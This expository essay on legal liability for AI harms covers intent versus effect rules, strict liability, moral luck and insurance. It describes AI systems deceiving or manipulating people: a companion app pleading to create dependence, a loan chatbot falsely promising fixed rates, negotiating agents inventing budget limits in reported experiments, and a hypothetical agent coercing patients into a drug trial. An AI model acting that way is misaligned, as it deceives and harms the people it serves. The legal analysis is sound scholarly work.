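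The app doesn't break the EU's AI Act just because people enjoy using it and some overuse it. The Commission distinguishes ordinary attempts to engage users from techniques that undermine their choices. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which is very close to what happened to Anna. If the company argued that the pleading was incidental, it would have to explain what it did to prevent the dependence its own analyst had predicted, and it did nothing. If it had trained the app to say goodnight politely and checked that this worked, the analyst's memo would be evidence that the company had taken care.

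The memo carries the most weight under California law. The company can't blame the app for deciding to plead, and after reading the memo it can hardly say that dependence was unforeseeable. It could object that the memo's prediction was dependence, not depression, but dependence can easily lead to depression. If the head of product was senior enough to count as a managing agent, the memo would also support a claim that the company consciously disregarded the danger, which could bring punitive damages.

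California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day as AB 316. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that restriction. The final law doesn't stop a company from training a companion to prolong conversations.

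Under the Product Liability Directive, Anna doesn't have to prove fault, but the memo would still help her show that the app carried a danger users didn't expect. It would also defeat any argument that nobody could have discovered the danger at the time. Her main difficulty would be proving causation, because lonely people are more likely to download a companion app, and some of them would have become depressed without it.

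### Certainty and innovation

Intent rules give developers certainty. A designer knows what she is trying to do when she launches a product, but she can't know everything it will do to half a million people. If the law forbids only certain aims, she can comply by not having them. Under a rule about effects, she might be liable for a pattern that appears a year later. That risk could deter her from launching something useful, especially if she runs a small company that can't afford auditors.

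Intent rules are less certain than they seem, because courts infer intent from circumstances, including badly worded emails. To avoid liability, a company would have to monitor what its staff write, which does nothing to prevent harm. Legislators can also make an effect rule more certain by specifying what testing is enough to comply.

Lawmakers can spare small companies the cost without switching to an intent rule. The abandoned Texas bill, H.B. 1709, required reasonable care but exempted small businesses. An intent rule may also encourage the wrong kind of innovation. Suppose one company trains its companion chatbot to say goodnight at eleven, and a competitor trains its chatbot to plead with users to stay. The first company will lose usage, and probably revenue, to the second, and the intent rule does nothing to correct this.

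A better argument for intent rules is that heavy penalties should go to people who deserve them. A fine of 7% of worldwide turnover is a severe response to an honest mistake. But a legislature can make the penalty depend on intent without making intent a condition of breaking the law. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors that affect the size of a fine. A company that manipulated people by accident might then have to fix its product but pay a smaller fine than one that did it deliberately.

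### Proof and prevention

Effect rules avoid a problem of proof. Anna can describe what the app did to her, but before she sues she cannot know that the memo exists. A regulator can investigate the app's effects by surveying real users or testing it with fictional users, even if the company's managers never write down their reasons.

Effects can be hard to prove too, and the company often holds the best evidence of them. Suppose it had kept a random group of users on an earlier version, and 0.5% of them became dependent, compared with 2% on the new one. The new version would then account for about 7,500 of the 10,000 dependent users. If Anna was typical of them, there is about a 75% chance that she would not have become dependent on the old version. She could use this figure only if the company ran the comparison and a court made it hand over the results. The Product Liability Directive helps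 her get the results, but it doesn't help if the company never ran the comparison.

Rules about effects can also prevent harm. A regulator can apply Article 5 as soon as significant harm is reasonably likely, so it could have acted on the memo before Anna downloaded the app. Texas's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, but only after finding an unlawful aim, and the company that made Anna's app didn't have one.

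Few effect rules ban a product for its bad effects alone. Colorado's 2024 act required only reasonable care, and the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation by a provider that takes proper precautions. Opponents of effect rules can fairly say that nearly every useful product harms somebody. If the app relieves the loneliness of 100,000 people and makes 10,000 dependent, banning it would also take it away from the people it helps. But the company could probably have kept most of the benefit by training the app not to plead.

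As with the hospital risk score, a company that looks for harm may also produce evidence against itself. Texas gives some protection to companies that discover violations through testing, but it does not require them to test. Colorado's impact assessments would have required companies to look for discrimination, at least in important decisions, but the legislature repealed them before any company had to carry one out.

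## Proposals to hold AI developers liable without proof of intent

The new AI statutes cover only a few kinds of harm. For the rest, courts apply older law, and many of its rules depend on what someone knew or intended. A politician who sues an American newspaper for defamation must show that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot generates the false story, there may be no person who knew about it.

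Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that such rules could let companies escape liability by using AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many legal rules make liability depend on the intention of whoever caused the harm.
2. Current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do.
3. When a program does work that a person used to do, those rules may therefore leave nobody liable.
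4. The program is not the right party to hold responsible anyway. People design, train and deploy it, and they create risks for others by doing so.
5. Courts should therefore hold those people to objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone had in mind.

Courts could hold developers liable without proof of intent in two ways. They could presume that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did, or they could look only at conduct. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people behind the program. Where the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for people who manage other people's money, they would apply the same standard when a program does the job. They argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

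Suppose a lender trains a sales chatbot to sign up as many borrowers as possible, and the chatbot learns to tell people their interest rate can never rise, because more of them sign when it does. A salesman who said this, knowing it was false, would be committing fraud. The lender's engineers only wanted more loans and never thought about what the chatbot would say about rates. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, their lack of intent is no defence if a reasonable lender would have tested the chatbot's answers first.

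Under current American law, however, the lender could be careless and still owe the borrowers nothing. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that negligence law requires people to guard against causing financial loss or distress only in narrow circumstances. He would extend the duty to cases where an AI agent does something that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The borrowers would still have to show that the lender had been careless, but not that anyone had meant to deceive them.

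Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must prove that the speaker had some awareness of the messages' threatening nature. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear that a court would misunderstand them. A program can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to it.

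But the company that runs a chatbot might be so worried about defamation suits that it makes the chatbot refuse every question about politicians' criminal records, including those with true and useful answers. Ayres and Balkin would require only reasonable filters and testing, which should reduce this problem without removing it.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think it matters much less whether machines have intentions, because legal intent has never depended only on what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable person would have taken him seriously. The law of intentional injury also treats people as intending whatever they know is substantially certain to follow from their acts. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts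 use intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, and can apply it to AI conduct too.

A court would then treat the conduct as intentional for one legal purpose at a time and attribute it to the people behind the system. A company might be bound by a contract that its AI agent negotiated, for example, even if the agent's bluffing could not support a criminal charge. The agent would not become a legal person. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for the court to consider:

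- how far the system chooses its own means;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour;
- whether the company uses it in a risky field or with vulnerable people.

They tested the first two in experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server while files became corrupted and software went missing. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits and cost constraints. An AI program designed and ran these experiments with little human steering and made the first evaluation of the results, so they need independent checking. If the results hold up, they would be evidence that a company sending such an agent to negotiate could have foreseen bluffing, which would help a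 claimant even if the court didn't consider intent.

Both Ayres and Balkin and Gervais and Nay would ascribe intentions to programs where that is useful, and both pairs hold people responsible, although Gervais and Nay present Ayres and Balkin as opponents. They differ mainly in how much depends on calling a wrong "intentional". In American law, an intentional wrong can bring punitive damages and leaves the defendant with fewer defences, so a developer has good reason to resist the label. Two of the five factors give the label little support, since neither being unexplainable nor talking to children makes a system more purposeful. These factors are reasons to make proof easier or to demand more care, and a court could do either without calling anything intentional.

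Gervais and Nay also discuss a chatbot that maximises "session time" by exploiting its users' emotional weaknesses. They write that the harm is "not an accident of the algorithm" but the successful execution of the design goal. But the goal in their example was longer sessions, and the users' distress was a means to that goal or a side effect. The example shows that the design reliably produces harm, but whether the designer accepted that harm still depends on what she knew.

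### Tigers, dynamite and AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to the development of unpredictable and hard-to-control AI systems. Under strict liability, an injured person can recover damages even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates this with someone whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger and someone hit by rubble from nearby blasting. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. Weil was still arguing for his proposal in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

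*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) criticises negligence law for requiring the victim to name something a reasonable developer would have done differently, where not building the system doesn't count. If a developer takes all the known precautions with a system that nobody knows how to make safe, the people the system injures get no compensation.

David Vladeck also makes a case for strict liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites his argument that advanced AI disrupts the usual relation between principal and agent so thoroughly that this may be the only stable rule. The paper favours fault-based liability in most cases, but acknowledges that strict liability compensates victims better when nobody can reconstruct what happened between the user and the system.

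The abnormally dangerous category suits some proxy harms better than others. It might cover an agent that can break into a power company's network, but it would be hard to apply to a video feed, because feeds are common and lost sleep is unlike the injuries that dynamite causes. A sleepless user would more naturally argue that the feed is a defective product. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American "strict" product liability has moved towards negligence in design cases. The claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For the feed, that might be a design with the bedtime reminder, so the user would again have to argue about what the designer should have done.

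### A $2 million precaution

A well-known test treats a developer as negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand set out the test in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a version of the test and notes that scholars still debate it.

Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. A $2 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $2 million. A developer who skips the precaution is negligent, because it would prevent $3 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs.

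| Rule | Developer's choice | Cost of the precaution | Damages the developer can expect to pay | Loss the victims can expect to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Skips it | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Negligence | Takes it | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability | Skips it | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Strict liability | Takes it | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |

The precaution saves the developer money under both negligence and strict liability, so a well-informed developer will take it either way. Under negligence, the developer's total costs are $2 million, and victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer bears that harm too, so its total costs are $4 million.

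This difference can affect whether the developer releases the system. Suppose the system would earn the developer $3 million before these costs. The developer would release it under negligence, making $1 million, but not under strict liability, where it would lose $1 million. If nobody else gains from the system, strict liability prevents a waste, because people would have borne $4 million in costs and risks to produce $3 million. But if the system would also bring $2.5 million in benefits to people who don't pay for it, its total value is $5.5 million, and strict liability blocks a system worth more than its costs and risks.

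Ramakrishnan gives great weight to such benefits. He thinks general-purpose AI models will produce many of them, and that strict liability may distort developers' decisions about whether and how to release useful capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes that governments pay for such benefits directly. In this example, a grant of $1.5 million would make the release profitable again, and the developer would still have to pay for any harm. This works only if officials can identify the benefits and will pay for them. But a court that excuses a developer because of public benefits may be relying on the developer's own forecast. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against presuming that developers can predict good outcomes accurately when their lawyers will argue that harm is impossible to predict.

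Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. Suppose another $500,000 of research would halve the remaining risk, from 0.4% to 0.2%, and so reduce expected harm by $1 million. A strictly liable developer would save that $1 million, twice what the research cost. Under negligence, a developer that has already taken the known precaution gains nothing from the research unless a court would find it careless to skip it. Weil thinks negligence requires only well-established safety practices. This limit matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

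He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they needn't decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. They would still have to decide what caused the harm, which in the K.G.M. and Raine cases was at least as hard as deciding whether the company had been careless.

### The innovation objection

*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider strict liability* identifies harm to innovation as the most common argument against strict liability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) makes this argument about liability in general. It notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed with limited exposure to lawsuits, and warns that liability could halt the software industry's growth.

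These examples show that protection from lawsuits often accompanies innovation, but not how much of the innovation depended on it. In the vaccine example, American law protected the makers from most suits, though not those over wilful misconduct, and in exchange let people with serious injuries claim from a public fund. Similar protection for AI developers would be easier to defend if it came with a similar fund.

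Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers. In exchange, certified developers would be protected from liability for their customers' misuse of their models. Proxy harm does not usually involve misuse, since a person who can't stop watching a feed is using it as the company hoped. But OpenAI has described Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT as misuse, so the scope of the protection would depend heavily on who defined the term.

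### Two laboratories and one accident

Suppose two laboratories each train a chatbot on user approval. They run the same tests, learn of the same 1% risk and skip the same $2 million precaution, but only one chatbot causes the $500 million harm. Under either liability rule, only the laboratory that made that chatbot has to pay the $500 million. Most people would probably also blame that laboratory more, although both made the same decision and neither controlled whether the harm occurred.

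Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous as *moral luck* in a pair of 1976 papers. Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and people would think worse of him if he shrugged it off. Nagel considered a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he can't stop when a child runs into the road, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only been slightly careless and may never think of it again.

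According to Nagel, people believe that nobody should be judged for what they can't control, but they keep judging by results, and he saw no satisfactory way to resolve the conflict. If people applied the belief consistently, they would also have to discount a person's circumstances and temperament, which that person didn't choose either, and there would be very little left to judge.

When two laboratories take the same risk and only one causes harm, that laboratory owes its victims an explanation, an apology and help. But a regulator who knows that both took the same risk should treat them alike when deciding whether to trust them with a more powerful model.

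People often don't know what risks a laboratory took if it avoided an accident, because an accident is usually what prompts them to investigate. An accident can also be evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury should be free to infer negligence from that behaviour alone. Liability would still require fault, but the outcome could help prove it.

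### Hart on punishment and choice

H.L.A. Hart, who told the story of the sea captain, argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that punishment should depend on choice. If the law punishes people only for what they could have avoided, they can predict when they will be punished and avoid it by obeying the law. Someone punished for an unavoidable accident loses that control, even if punishing her sets a useful example. Hart therefore objected to strict liability in criminal law. He also questioned why someone who tries to do harm should receive a lighter sentence because the attempt happened to fail. By that reasoning, the two laboratories should receive the same punishment.

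*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online proposal written after the break-in at Hugging Face, rejects Hart's limit. It would treat anyone who deploys a model as having done whatever the model does, under both criminal and civil law. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself.

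One reader argued that if a dog bites a stranger, the owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had intentionally bitten the victim himself. The proposal's author replied that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog, and that when a company is convicted, it usually pays a fine and its chief executive stays out of prison. Another reader pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge companies over a single employee's misconduct.

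Hart's argument has less force for a company than for a person, since a company can't go to prison and can budget for a fine as it does for other costs. But the public also takes a conviction to mean that the defendant did something seriously wrong. If courts convicted companies that had taken every reasonable precaution, people would learn little from a conviction about how a company had behaved.

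### Paying without blame

A common reply to the problem of moral luck is to base compensation on the harm caused and blame on the fault. The unlucky laboratory would pay its victims $500 million, but both laboratories would deserve the same criticism for skipping the precaution, and a regulator could fine them equally. If both had taken the precaution and one had still caused harm, strict liability would require that laboratory to pay, but no one would have to condemn it.

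Unless a blameless laboratory pays for the harm, the loss falls on victims who are also blameless, so either outcome may seem unfair. The laboratory chose to run the risk and hoped to profit from it, which is a fair reason to make it bear the loss rather than people who had no say. The reason is weaker if most of the benefit goes to the public. A public fund may then be fairer, such as New Zealand's, which has compensated people for accidental injuries since 1974 regardless of fault. Gervais and Nay also mention pooled funds as an option for AI.

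Compensation and blame are hard to keep apart when the sums are very large. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron described two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each take their eyes off the road for a moment. Only Fate hits someone, and he owes millions of dollars for a lapse that Fortune also committed. Calling the payment compensation does little to make it feel less like a punishment. Insurance helps because equally risky drivers pay the same premium, and the insurer pays the injured person. The two laboratories could insure themselves in the same way.

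### The advantage of not looking

Rules that depend on what developers actually knew give them a reason to avoid finding out. The law's oldest remedy for this is the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

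The feed's designer would meet that test if she strongly suspected what the night-time figures would show and told her analysts not to look, but not if she had never wondered about sleep. Gervais and Nay suggest that failing to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may support an inference that the developer was aware of the danger. That goes further than *Global-Tech*, which distinguished wilful blindness from carelessness. A developer who doesn't test may be avoiding the answer, but she may also be short of time or complacent.

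A duty to test covers all of these cases because it applies whether or not the developer suspected anything. Ayres and Balkin include it in reasonable care, along with duties to choose training material carefully and to keep updating a system as new problems appear. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) propose that developers document their safety measures and testing, following models from nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. If such records were compulsory, a gap in them would be evidence against the developer.

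Under negligence, a developer who tests her system may still produce evidence against herself, as the maker of the hospital score could. Under strict liability, she owes the same compensation whether or not she knew of the risk, so she may as well test for it and prevent what harm she can. A reader of the no-fault proposal saw this as a major advantage.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can fully solve the problem. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies on them to find. Strict liability wouldn't entirely remove this deterrent, because test results could still help a claimant prove that the system caused her injury, and what the company knew would still affect punitive damages. He therefore wants to give the government or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate properly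 before anyone is hurt.

### When the developer can't pay

The earlier calculation assumed that the developer could pay $500 million. If it has only $100 million, skipping the precaution exposes it to a 1% chance of losing $100 million, an expected cost of $1 million. Under either rule, it won't spend $2 million on the precaution, and if the harm occurs, the victims will recover at most a fifth of their losses.

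A developer with $250 million would behave differently under the two rules. Skipping the precaution has an expected cost of $2.5 million under both. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes that cost entirely, so it is worth its $2 million price. Under strict liability, the developer is still liable if the harm happens anyway, so the precaution only cuts its expected payments to $1 million. That saves $1.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Strict liability can therefore deter a company less than negligence does if the company is too small to pay for the harm it risks, provided that courts can recognise a missing precaution.

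Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, with higher cover for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. If the developer had to insure the full $500 million, a fair premium would be about $5 million without the precaution and $2 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. The precaution would be worth taking again, and the victims would be paid. A developer couldn't release a system unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to cover itself. This depends on insurers being able to judge the risk, and they have very few serious accidents involving AI agents to learn from.

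A cap on liability would make insurance easier to buy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the limit. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggested the act as a possible model for AI, according to Weil's reply to the paper. But a low cap weakens the incentive to be careful. In the example, a strictly liable developer would skip the $2 million precaution if the cap were below about $333 million. A regulator could require the precaution instead, as nuclear regulators do. Weil objects that nuclear engineers know how to make a power plant safe, whereas no regulator could write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

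Some harms would be too large for any insurer to cover. Weil would charge developers for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in cases that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug and, when honest recruitment fails, deceives and coerces people into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The hundred patients would split that amount as punitive damages, receiving $20 million each on top of compensation.

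This punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely exceed nine times. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness. Weil argues that state courts can change both rules, but he thinks legislation is more likely to do so. The award he proposes charges the developer for the risk, without implying that the developer was wicked. But the developer pays it only if a smaller accident happens first. If just one such release in ten led to an accident like this one, a developer could expect to pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the court increased the award to make up for this.

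Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. In a discussion of his proposal, Weil acknowledged this as a "Goodhart problem", since the law would use visible accidents as a proxy for hidden risk. He would base the award on how much the precautions that prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger danger. Juries would have to estimate this with help from expert witnesses, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop better methods of estimating it.
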